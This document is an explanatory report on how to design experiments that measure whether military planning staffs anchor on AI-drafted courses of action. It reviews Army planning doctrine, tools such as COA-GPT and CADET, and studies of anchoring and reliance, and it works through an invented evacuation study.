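# Experimental designs for measuring anchoring of military plans on AI drafts

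## How staffs plan and where AI drafts enter

A military staff is the group of officers who prepare a plan for a commander. In a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, the staff reads the order from the next higher headquarters, works out several ways of carrying out the mission, tests them against what the enemy might do, and writes the order that the battalions will follow. Armies have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work. These models can write a readable plan in seconds, so a staff may now start from an AI draft instead of an empty page. An AI draft is a plan, or part of one, that an AI system writes and the staff receives before it has finished its own.

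Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency of final judgements to stay close to a starting point. If anchoring affects military plans, a staff will keep some of a draft's choices merely because the draft came first. This is hard to detect from a single plan, because the draft may have been right and a mission seldom has an agreed correct answer to score the plan against. Detecting it takes an experiment in which several staffs plan the same mission and the experimenter controls the drafts. The experiment's design depends on when in the planning process a draft arrives and what the staff has written by then.

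### The seven steps and what they leave on paper

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step procedure set out in its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020). Staffs normally take the steps in order, though they may return to earlier ones as they learn more. Other armies plan in much the same way. For example, in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) work from a four-part version that runs from mission analysis to the choice of a plan.

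The first step, receipt of mission, is mostly preparation. The staff gathers maps and the higher headquarters' order, and the chief of staff draws up a timetable. By rule, the headquarters keeps no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to subordinate units. The step ends with a warning order, a short notice that lets those units start preparing.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the unit must do. Officers list the tasks stated or implied in the higher order, along with facts, assumptions and constraints, and they study the ground and the enemy's likely actions. They brief the commander, who approves a mission statement and then issues planning guidance. A second warning order follows.

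At this step, the commander may use planning guidance to name solutions to examine and others that he or she will not accept, so a staff often has a human starting proposal before it receives one from an AI. The staff also chooses its criteria for comparing solutions before developing any, which the U.S. Army says helps remove a source of bias. The Army's example criteria include expected casualties, with a benchmark of 136, and the number of changes to the unit's organisation, with fewer than seven counted as an advantage. A staff that reads a finished proposal before choosing its criteria loses some of that protection, because it can unintentionally choose criteria that favour the proposal.

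In the third step, the staff develops courses of action. A course of action (COA) is one candidate way of carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. Suppose a brigade must cross a river and seize a town on the far side. One COA might send the main attack over a northern crossing with a feint in the south, and another might reverse the two. The staff weighs its own combat power against the enemy's, generates options, places forces on the map, refines the concept and assigns headquarters to control the parts. It records each COA in a sketch, which maps units, boundaries and objectives, and a statement, which explains in prose who does what and why. The Army's rule of thumb is to spend 15 to 20 percent of planning time on COA development, or between three and a half and five hours of a 24-hour cycle, and this short window makes a ready-made COA more tempting here than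 at any other step.

The next step is COA analysis, which staffs do by wargaming. Some officers play the enemy, and the group talks or moves through each COA as a sequence of action, reaction and counteraction. They may divide the map into belts that run across the line of advance, follow one avenue of approach from start to finish, or examine a single critical area marked off as a box. A recorder enters the results in a synchronization matrix, a table that shows what each part of the force is doing at each stage of the operation. Wargaming exposes gaps in a COA, so staffs usually change it somewhat during this step.

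The staff then compares the surviving COAs, often in a decision matrix that scores each one on the criteria from mission analysis and gives more weight to the more important criteria. At COA approval, the staff presents the comparison and its recommendation in a decision briefing. The commander may accept a COA, modify it, or send the staff back to develop another. In the last step, orders production, the staff turns the approved COA into an operation order with five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal) and annexes for the details.

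The order describes only the chosen COA. Any rejected COAs appear only in the sketches, statements and matrices from the middle steps. An experimenter who collects only the order cannot tell whether a staff kept a draft after testing it against two serious alternatives or never developed an alternative.

### What makes a COA valid

Before wargaming a course of action (COA), the staff checks it against five screening criteria. A COA is feasible if the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. It is acceptable if the advantage gained justifies the losses, the resources used and the risk, and suitable if it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance. It is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other COAs, for instance in its scheme of manoeuvre or its use of the reserve. It is complete if it covers the whole operation, including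 the main effort, the tasks that support it and the conditions the force has to bring about.

The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) now sets out the process, replacing chapters of an older manual. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), an Army handbook on common planning failures, treats the 2022 publication as the governing doctrine. The Marines use the same five tests. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* teaches students that a COA must pass these tests and then others that the commander chooses, such as speed, limits on casualties or concentration of combat power.

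These criteria screen out bad COAs but do not identify the best one, and several quite different COAs for the river crossing could pass all five. Four of the criteria can be applied to a single COA, so a competent AI draft can pass them without being compared with an alternative. Only the distinguishability criterion requires comparing COAs, and a staff can meet it on paper by presenting a draft it likes alongside two weak alternatives it does not intend to choose.

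### Anchoring, from numbers to plans

The concept of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the percentage themselves. The number carried no information about Africa, yet the median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

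Tversky and Kahneman explained the result as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the value in front of them, move towards what seems right, and stop too early. They found the same pattern when the starting value came from the subject's own unfinished arithmetic. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, where the first few multiplications give smaller numbers. The correct answer is 40,320.

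Unlike a number from a spun wheel, a plan combines many linked choices and comes with reasons, some of them good, so a staff may keep part of it on its merits. There is also usually no true value, like the actual percentage of African countries in the UN, against which to measure error.

### Two kinds of AI draft

Armies use the phrase "AI-drafted plan" both for a staff's own plan that AI has put into the required format and for a plan that AI has proposed.

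The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools to turn spoken plans into formatted orders at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three captains on its staff described the rotation for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for about twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Software transcribed the talk, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The staff produced three complete orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours.

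The plans officer had already built the courses of action (COAs) by hand with the commander and the operations officer. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters that keeping AI out of COA development was deliberate. He said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. He did see a use for AI in testing COAs that people had already made.

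Formatting drafts carry their own risks. The captains found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the map lines units use to coordinate their advance), invented names for control measures, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains reported that their section chiefs caught these errors, but nobody planted errors to measure how many would get through. A staff could well leave a wrong timing in an order because the order looked finished. But it could not adopt its plan's main idea from such a draft, because the staff had supplied that idea itself.

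COA-GPT, a system from the Army Research Laboratory, produces drafts that propose courses of action (COAs). It gives a language model excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks, together with the mission, the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). The model returns several COAs within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a picture. The user selects one and requests changes in plain language until the commander approves the revised version.

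In the test mission, friendly forces had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Any COA for that mission has to assign units to bridges. A user who begins with the model's draft has a starting point for each assignment, and their role is then to object to it.

Goecks and Waytowich did not set out to study that effect. They ran the COAs in a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, where a plan earned ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly loss. To keep the comparison fair, they also limited the human feedback to two instructions fixed in advance. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound COAs faster than the alternatives they tried, including an expert human. This is some evidence of the drafts' quality, but it comes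 from a game with a scripted enemy. The experiment also doesn't show how far a real staff, free to ask for anything, would move from the first version.

Bell's doubts and the laboratory's results point in opposite directions on whether AI can write a good COA. The dispute matters less for anchoring than one might expect, because a staff can lean on a poor draft as well as a good one, and leaning on a poor one does more damage. Anchoring depends on who chose the scheme of manoeuvre, so only a draft that proposes the COA can anchor the choice of COA.

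Mission analysis is harder to classify. The Fort Polk brigade also used AI to extract tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order. A constraint missing from that list could steer the staff towards a particular COA, but through faulty information about the problem rather than a proposed solution. The captains noted approvingly that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline behaves very differently from one facing empty paragraphs.

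### How far AI drafting has spread

Public evidence for formatting drafts comes from working staffs, while the evidence for proposing drafts comes mostly from experiments. In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, COA-GPT was there as a scientific testbed, with a new interface that lets leaders draw their intent on a shared map. The DVIDS announcement contained no results. COA-GPT was one of more than 90 technologies at the event, which involved forces from the United States and four allied countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The laboratory's questions for later work include how generative AI shifts the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs.

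General-purpose models have spread more widely. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for the defence workforce, for document-heavy planning and logistics work, War on the Rocks reported. Two months earlier the department had launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and generates options for commanders from what it finds within seconds. These options are much closer to a proposed COA than to a formatted transcript. The same article describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software built COAs alongside human planners.

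Allied headquarters are also trying such tools, though published accounts rarely describe what the tools write. On 20 October 2026 the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which relays the report, does not specify whether the tools proposed COAs or only processed documents. In the US Army's *Avenger Triad 25 validates allied interoperability for large-scale combat operations*, a NATO land command officer spoke of faster planning with AI support but did not say what the AI drafted. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korean defence research, conclude that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature COA-generating systems are.

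A staff can get a proposed COA without a dedicated system, because an officer with access to a general-purpose model can type in the mission and ask for three. At Fort Polk, only the staff's own rule prevented this. In a Modern War Institute article about the rotation, captains argue that other brigades should write limits on AI authorship into their standing procedures before the pressure of operations tests those limits.

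## What counts as anchoring when no plan is the right answer

Grades from experienced officers can't reliably show whether an AI draft damaged a plan. Staffs with a draft may earn lower grades than staffs without one even if the draft did no damage, and equal grades can hide damage. An experiment with CADET, a rule-based planning program older than today's language models, shows how both can happen.

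### Why grades cannot settle the matter

CADET (the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) took a course of action that people had sketched and worked out which unit would do what, when, by which route and with what losses. It produced a synchronization matrix with up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) compared CADET's matrices with those of human staffs in a blind test.

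The CADET experiment used five scenarios of brigade-sized attacks from past US Army exercises, along with the matrices that the original staffs had written by hand. Each matrix had probably taken four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 hours of labour. CADET produced a matrix for each of the same courses of action. A retired officer reviewed these and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries, for a total of about 0.4 hours of labour per matrix.

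Judges might favour or penalise a plan because it looked computer-made, so the team prepared every matrix in two styles. They left one copy of each matrix unchanged and altered the other. In the altered staff matrices, they used standard abbreviations and correct spelling to make them look machine-made. In the altered CADET matrices, they added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms. This produced four series of five matrices. Nine judges, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each received four matrices at random, never two from the same scenario. Nobody told them how the plans had been made. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness, with 5 meaning typical quality. They also described how the plan compared with those they usually see.

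The four series had mean grades between 3.9 and 5.0, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 2.4. Across both styles, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staffs 4.4. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. It describes the same experiment but gives the scale as 0 to 10. Kott and colleagues concluded that the tool saves much time without loss of quality.

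The grades vary too much to support so strong a conclusion. Nine judges with four matrices each make 36 gradings, or 18 for CADET and 18 for the staffs if they divide evenly. With a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages of 18 has a standard error of 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 0.67. The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 1.3 points either side of the observed gap of 0.2, so CADET's matrices could have been anywhere from a point and a half worse than the staffs' to a point better. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the gradings as independent although each judge supplied four.

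The published means also allow a comparison that is not in the paper. The staff matrices averaged 3.9 in human style, the lowest of the four series. The highest mean, 5.0, must belong to the same matrices in machine style, because CADET's two series averaged only 4.2 together and its machine-style series averaged 4.4. The same plans therefore scored about a point higher when they were presented more tidily. With so few gradings, that difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the difference between human and machine content.

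Planners still disagree when a plan is broken into small items. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), which tests how well language models perform mission analysis, had four credentialed planners give pass/fail verdicts on 190 items, each about whether a brief made one specific point or mistake. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. Planners who disagree about single points are unlikely to agree more closely on the merit of a whole plan.

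More judges and more plans would reduce the scatter in the grades, but even precise grades would not show where a plan's content came from. In the CADET test, at least 97 percent of the machine's entries reached the judges unchanged, and the grades were about equal. A staff that copies an average draft earns the same grade as one that spends all day writing an average plan of its own. If the draft is very good, a staff that copies it without reading it may even earn the highest grade. The same limit applies to a follow-up in which a team with CADET and a team without it produced plans of comparable quality.

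### Influence, adoption, reliance and anchoring

The retired officer may have edited the matrix lightly because he checked every entry and found little to correct, or because he stopped looking once it seemed sound. To tell which, we need to separate four things that people tend to treat as one when they say that a staff "used" a draft.

Influence is any difference the draft makes to the final plan. If a staff reads a draft that proposes crossing the river in the north and chooses a southern crossing because it dislikes that proposal, the draft has influenced the plan even though the plan contains nothing from the draft. Adoption of content is narrower, because it requires material to pass from the draft into the plan. A northern crossing in both documents would not prove adoption, since the staff might have chosen it without the draft.

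Justified reliance means adopting, for good reasons, what the draft proposes. For example, the staff may have tested the northern crossing and found it best, or had grounds to trust the draft on that point and better uses for its time. Anchoring is the draft's influence beyond what its merits or information justify. It also leads staffs to adopt what the draft proposes, and both can affect the same choice by the same staff.

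The similarity between a plan and an AI draft can't show whether the staff anchored on the draft or was justified in relying on it. Two staffs could receive the same draft and submit plans that agree with it on nine of ten main choices, even though one wargamed three courses of action before returning to the draft's and the other only corrected a unit designation. Their orders could be identical word for word, so no measure of similarity would distinguish them. The staffs differ in what they would have done if the draft had made another choice or contained a mistake, which their orders don't record.

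Researchers who study AI advice usually solve this problem by using tasks with a known correct answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. They say people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They also warn that agreement with an AI does not by itself show how its advice affected anyone.

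In many such experiments, participants make a decision before seeing the AI's advice and another afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first decision to the AI's wrong one, and correct reliance as switching from a wrong first decision to the AI's correct one. If the first decision agrees with the advice, this method gives no information about reliance.

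This procedure does not suit military staffs. Without an agreed correct plan, nobody can label their switches right or wrong. Asking them to finish their own plan before seeing the draft would also remove the condition under study, in which the draft comes first. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe the same difficulty for life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements. They argue that overreliance is harder to detect where no clear benchmark exists and may have larger consequences there.

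### The case for accepting a sound draft

Some planners would object that a staff that keeps most of a good draft is doing its job well. Time spent improving an adequate plan leaves the battalions less time for their own preparation. Kott and colleagues cite General Patton's view that a good plan carried out at once is better than a perfect one a week later.

The drafts may also be better than what the staff would write. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, reports on DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in 2025. People took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and only 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 percent. These are initial results from an Air Force public affairs office, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. If they are even roughly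 right, however, an officer who often overrides the machine will make plans worse. One operator called some of the outputs about 80 percent solutions and a good foundation, and Ground and colleagues had earlier used the same figure for what a tool like CADET might offer.

A related defence comes from psychology. People have limited time and attention, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. What looks like anchoring could then be a reasonable way to use limited time and attention.

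An experiment that counted every retained choice as anchoring would penalize staffs for agreeing with good advice. But an 80 percent solution is only useful if the staff finds the remaining 20 percent. Saving time is a weak reason to keep a mistake that a ten-minute check would have exposed.

The efficiency argument is strongest where two options are equally good, because keeping the draft's option does no harm and debating it wastes time. Across many plans, though, this habit could make staffs easier to predict. Some of the planners whom CADET's developers interviewed feared that computer-assisted plans would be predictable to the enemy. If staffs always let the same model choose between equally good options, an enemy with access to that model has a better chance of guessing the choice.

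To isolate anchoring, an experimenter needs choices where the draft's merits cannot explain its influence on the staff. Either the options are equally good, or the evidence available to the staff is against the draft.

### What a checkable puzzle gives up

Another option is to replace the military mission with a planning problem that has a checkable answer. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Gripper, a standard puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. A plan is a list of moves, and it is correct if the robot can make every move and the balls end up in the right rooms.

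Thirty people recruited online saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program that was always correct. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. One of these three gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let participants request a revision from a step they chose. Participants accepted or rejected each plan, with a bonus for accuracy, and rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7.

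Each plan was either right or wrong, so the researchers could compare participants' trust with the accuracy of their judgements. Out of two plans, participants judged an average of 1.76 correctly for the search program, 1.52 for the plain language model, and 1.38 for the language model when they could ask for a revision. Yet their final trust averaged 4.45 for the revising model and 3.85 for the plain one. These differences between the two models were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that a chance to revise makes people more trusting without making them better judges. Explanations raised accuracy significantly, to 1.76, but participants read in the explanation whether the plan worked before deciding.

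The gain in certainty makes the design much less useful for studying anchoring. Participants judged finished plans instead of writing their own, so they could not keep half of a draft and rework the rest. They worked alone, without an opponent and mostly without consequences. Gripper does contain arbitrary choices, since the robot can often lift a ball with either gripper, but people who can only accept or reject a plan cannot show which option they prefer. The puzzle also lacks the conflicts between speed, risk and surprise that make several military plans defensible.

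An experimenter can still usefully put a small, checkable problem inside an open mission without claiming to know the right plan. For example, officers may disagree about the best plan but agree that a 52-tonne truck cannot use a bridge that bears 40 tonnes.

### Four questions about the same staff

Anchoring research has never depended on a correct answer as much as reliance research does. Its usual measure is the anchoring index of Jacowitz and Kahneman, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies to language models. The index is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors, so calculating it doesn't require the true answer. A value near zero means no anchoring, and a positive value means that estimates moved towards the anchor. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10),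 or about 0.36, which means that the answers moved roughly a third as far as the anchors did.

The calculation needs only two randomly formed groups with different starting points that carry no information. Experimenters can set up the same comparison with drafts, even though plans are not numbers. Let Y(d) be the final plan that a particular staff would write after receiving draft d, where d is version A, version B or 0 for no draft. Each staff has three possible plans, Y(0), Y(A) and Y(B). If Y(A) differs from Y(0), version A would influence that staff.

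Nobody can observe all three plans from the same staff, because a staff that has planned a mission once cannot approach it fresh a second time. For example, a mission might require a choice between an east pier and a west pier, with version A of the draft using the east one. Some staffs would choose east whatever they received, some would always choose west, some would follow the draft, and a few might do the opposite of what it proposed. A staff that receives version A and chooses the east pier could be following the draft, or it could be one that would choose east anyway.

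Random assignment solves this for groups, though not for single staffs. Each group gets roughly the same mix of staffs, so apart from chance, the drafts account for any difference between the groups' plans. This holds only if staffs do not see each other's drafts or plans and every staff in a group gets the same version of the draft. An experimenter can then ask four questions.

Researchers can test whether a draft changes plans by comparing the plans of unaided staffs, Y(0), with those of staffs given draft A or draft B, Y(A) and Y(B). All the staffs must have the same orders, maps, data and time. If the draft mentions a minefield that the unaided staffs have never heard of, the plans will differ because of the minefield. Even with equal information, a difference shows that the draft influenced the plans, but not whether the staffs had good reasons to plan differently.

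*Do plans follow features that carry no information?* This test compares Y(A) with Y(B), where A and B differ in choices that the experimenter made at random. The options must be equally good, both on the map and in combination with the rest of the draft. If the east pier works better with the draft's timetable, a staff that keeps the timetable has a reason to keep the pier.

Unlike the subjects who watched the wheel spin, a staff does not know that a coin toss chose the pier and may reasonably suppose that the AI had a reason. That supposition is less reasonable if every staff has all the data behind the draft, because the staff can then see that no reason exists. Following the draft may still be a harmless way to break a tie. The comparison shows that the draft determined the staff's choice, but not that it made the plan worse.

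One test of anchoring is whether a detectable error in the AI draft survives into the staff's plan. The experimenter compares staffs whose draft contained the error with staffs whose draft did not, and with unaided staffs, because people also make mistakes without AI. A competent staff must be able to find the error in the time available, using material it holds, and planners must agree that it is an error. Otherwise the staff was misled rather than anchored. Reliance on the draft is hardest to justify in this test because the evidence contradicts the draft. An error could still survive because of haste rather than anchoring, and a single surviving error is not enough to tell which was the cause.

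*Does the search for options narrow?* The final plan omits rejected options, so answering this requires a second quantity. Let S(d) be the set of alternatives the staff would seriously consider after receiving draft d. The comparison is then between S(0) and each of S(A) and S(B). This assumes that working papers or recordings reveal what the staffs considered, and do so equally well in every group. The answer is not obvious. Kott and colleagues expected fast planning tools to let officers explore more courses of action, including unconventional ones. A narrower search would not prove anchoring, since a staff with a good draft may need fewer alternatives.

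The answers are most useful together. Keeping the draft's pier but catching its errors may be a sensible use of the draft, since it saves the staff's attention for choices that matter, but keeping both the pier and the errors while considering no alternatives is much harder to defend.

### An invented study of an evacuation

An invented study can show how these comparisons work. A brigade must bring 3,000 civilians from an inland town to a port and load them onto ships. Twenty-four staffs, each with six officers, plan the mission. The experimenter randomly assigns eight staffs to plan unaided, eight to receive version A of an AI draft and eight to receive version B. Although there are 144 officers, each staff hands in one plan, so the study has 24 units to analyse.

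All the staffs receive the same order, maps, unit list, engineer data and fuel tables, and have eight hours. The drafts arrive after mission analysis, when the staffs have chosen their criteria for comparing courses of action. The experimenter tells the staffs that an AI system wrote the draft, which is true of the original text. The two versions are edited copies of that text. For each arbitrary feature, a separate coin toss decided which copy got which option.

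| Part of the draft | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pier | East | West |
| Start of the move | 0300 | 0500 |
| Battalion that secures the road | 1st | 2nd |
| Site of the reserve | Sawmill | Quarry |
| Planted flaw | Trucks too heavy for the bridge | Fuel arrives after vehicles run dry |

The two piers have the same depth, length and road access. The battalions match in strength, vehicles and distance from the road, and the sawmill and the quarry offer the reserve equal cover and equally quick routes. Of the four features, the start time is the one whose options are least certain to be equal. A 0300 start gives the convoy two more hours of darkness, and a 0500 start gives the soldiers two more hours of rest. The ships wait until evening, so either hour leaves enough time, but officers may still prefer one of them. The choices of the eight unaided staffs will give some indication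 of whether they do.

Version A moves the civilians in trucks that weigh 52 tonnes when loaded. Every plan has to use the only bridge between the town and the port, which can bear at most 40 tonnes. The truck's weight is in the unit list and the bridge's limit is in the engineer data, so a staff has to compare the two to notice the problem. The unit list also includes lighter trucks, which version B uses.

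The fuel convoy arrives in time in version A, but not until 1300 in version B. By the fuel tables, the vehicles can run for only six hours on a full tank, so they run out of fuel at 1100 if they start at 0500 and at 0900 if they start at 0300. Changing the draft's start time to the other option therefore does not remove the flaw in version B.

The experimenter could also have the 24 plans graded, but if the grades varied as much as they did in the CADET test, they would be of little use. With one grade per plan and a standard deviation of 2 again, the difference between the mean grades of two groups of eight would have a standard error of 2 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or one point. Only a difference of about two points on a ten-point scale would be distinguishable from chance. By contrast, any two readers of an order can agree on which pier it uses and which trucks it sends over the bridge. The experimenter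 therefore collects each staff's final order, along with the sketches, statements and matrices for every COA it developed.

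## Comparing staffs that plan with and without an AI draft

The simplest experiment on anchoring gives an AI draft to some staffs and not to others, then compares their plans. A difference between the groups shows that the draft influenced the plans. But a draft also saves time, supplies ready-made calculations and names its author, and any of these could cause the difference. To find out which one did, the experimenter adds groups that differ from the original ones in one respect.

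### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter forms the staffs first, then randomly assigns each one to plan with or without the AI draft. Assigning officers individually would not work, because six officers at one table share whatever any of them has read. Forming the staffs first matters because an instructor who already knows which staff will get the draft may put the weaker planners there to help them.

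With only 24 staffs, simple random assignment could put most of the experienced ones in one group. In the evacuation study, the experimenter therefore ranks the staffs by their officers' planning experience and divides the ranking into eight sets of three. Within each set, one staff plans unaided, one receives version A and one receives version B.

All the staffs have the same mission, number of officers, software and deadline. Time pressure has to be equal because it may make officers trust faulty output, a hypothesis that a West Point study covered by Defense One (2026) set out to test. Information is harder to keep equal. A draft for the evacuation contains both choices, such as which pier to use, and results, such as the driving time to the port. An unaided staff has the data to work out the driving time but may never do so. The experimenter can solve this by giving every staff a sheet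 of such results, without proposals or anything that would reveal a planted flaw.

Every staff also hands in its order and working papers, including its criteria for comparing courses of action (COAs), at the same points. If only the staffs with a draft had to justify their choices in writing, doing so could change their plans. The people who read the orders and record their contents should not know which group each staff was in.

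Suppose both versions of the evacuation draft have the civilians move in a single convoy, although a staff could also move them in several waves. Comparing staffs that received a draft with unaided staffs can show whether the draft influenced this choice. Comparing version A with version B can't, because both versions make the same choice. In the invented results, 14 of the 16 staffs with a draft (87.5 percent) choose a single convoy, compared with 3 of the 8 unaided staffs (37.5 percent), a gap of 50 percentage points. If the draft made no difference, a simple random draw would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time.

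The draft therefore very probably influenced the choice, but the staffs may not have anchored on it. A single convoy could be the better solution, and the draft may have helped them see that.

### The time that a draft saves

A staff with a draft might spend one hour developing courses of action where an unaided staff spends three. If both have eight hours, the staff with the draft has two more hours for wargaming, and the extra wargaming may be what persuades it to use a single convoy.

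A headquarters that wants to know the effect of adopting AI drafts should keep the deadline equal and accept this difference, since saving time is one effect of a draft. A researcher who wants to isolate anchoring needs another group, such as eight unaided staffs with ten hours each. If seven of them choose a single convoy, extra time for analysis can explain the original gap, and the draft probably led staffs to a choice that careful work supports. If only three do, the extra time doesn't explain the gap.

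Giving the staffs with a draft only six hours is a less useful test, because it adds time pressure and assumes that the experimenter knows in advance how much time the draft will save. Observers should record how long every staff spends on each step, because checking someone else's plan can take longer than expected.

### A human draft and a change of label

Staffs worked from old plans, the commander's guidance and other people's proposals long before AI. Adding a group that receives a human officer's draft can show whether staffs anchor differently on AI drafts. If staffs keep just as much of the officer's draft, banning AI drafts would not stop anchoring, because staffs would anchor on whatever they received instead.

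Comparing staffs given an AI draft with staffs given an officer's draft does not isolate the effect of authorship. The officer's draft may be shorter, less polished or better suited to the terrain, and staffs could be responding to those differences rather than to who wrote it. The experimenter can match the drafts for length, format and main choices, but other differences will remain. Removing them requires giving two groups the same text and telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that an officer did.

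*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers asked 300 people with a background in computer science to prepare three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, and analysed the work of 297. A computer picked one of each participant's abstracts at random, and the participant could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted it. About half of the participants received the original human-written abstracts, and the rest received abstracts that GPT-4o had written about the same papers. Only some participants in each group learned the source of the text.

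The researchers measured and averaged the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the starting text into the edited one.

| Starting text | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310.0 | 247.9 |
| AI-written | 245.1 | 210.5 |

When the texts had no label (first column), authors changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones, and also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, although some may have guessed the source. Disclosing the source (compared along each row) reduced the edits to human abstracts by about 62 characters, which was statistically significant, and to AI abstracts by about 35, which was not.

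Hazra and colleagues' figures are too noisy to support their conclusion that disclosure mainly matters for human-written text. The two reductions differ by about 27 characters, with a standard error of about 40 based on the published standard deviations. The true standard error is probably larger, because this calculation treats the abstracts as independent although each author edited three.

Light editing is not necessarily a sign of anchoring either. When authors were not told the source of the abstracts, reviewers who also did not know it accepted 71 percent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 percent of the edited human ones, so the lighter editing did no visible harm. Authors with doctorates, unlike authors overall, edited the AI abstracts more heavily, which is a good reason to balance experience across groups of military staffs too.

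To measure how staffs use drafts, the design needs a group with no starting text, since everyone in the experiment began with an abstract. It also needs to swap labels, because Hazra and colleagues gave authors only correct ones, so nobody read an AI abstract labeled as human. In experiments they cite by Fiedler and Döpke, which swapped labels on German theses, evaluators preferred texts labeled as human even when the label was false. Officers might likewise distrust a draft labeled as AI-written, which would weaken anchoring, or they might defer to it.

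Swapping labels usually means lying to some participants. Experimenters can avoid this by having an officer revise the AI's draft before the experiment, so that both contributed to the text. They then tell one group only about the officer and the other only about the AI, which is true but incomplete in each case, and explain the full history to everyone afterwards. If seven of eight staffs choose a single convoy under either label, the label made little difference to that choice. If seven do so when told about the AI but only four when told about the officer, the AI label may have increased the draft's influence, though a gap that size between groups of eight could easily be chance.

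### A later draft, or two drafts

If staffs anchor on a draft because it comes first, they should anchor less when it comes second. To test this, the experimenter asks another group to hand in a sketch of a COA before receiving the draft.

Earlier studies disagree about whether this helps. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports tests of several designs of route-planning software with 30 airline pilots. In some cases the software recommended a route that saved the most fuel but was riskier than necessary. According to the summary in *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, pilots were less likely to adopt such a route if they had explored the problem before seeing the software's answer.

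Hayes and colleagues looked for the same effect among 18 people with experience in the US Army or Air Force, and did not find it. Their program, Weasel, lists courses of action an enemy might take. Each person worked on three scenarios, using a different method for each. In two of the methods, people wrote their own list before seeing Weasel's, and in the third they saw Weasel's list first. In one scenario, Weasel's list omitted every course in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Five people made the same omission with Weasel's help, but only one did when working by hand. Four of the five had written their own list first.

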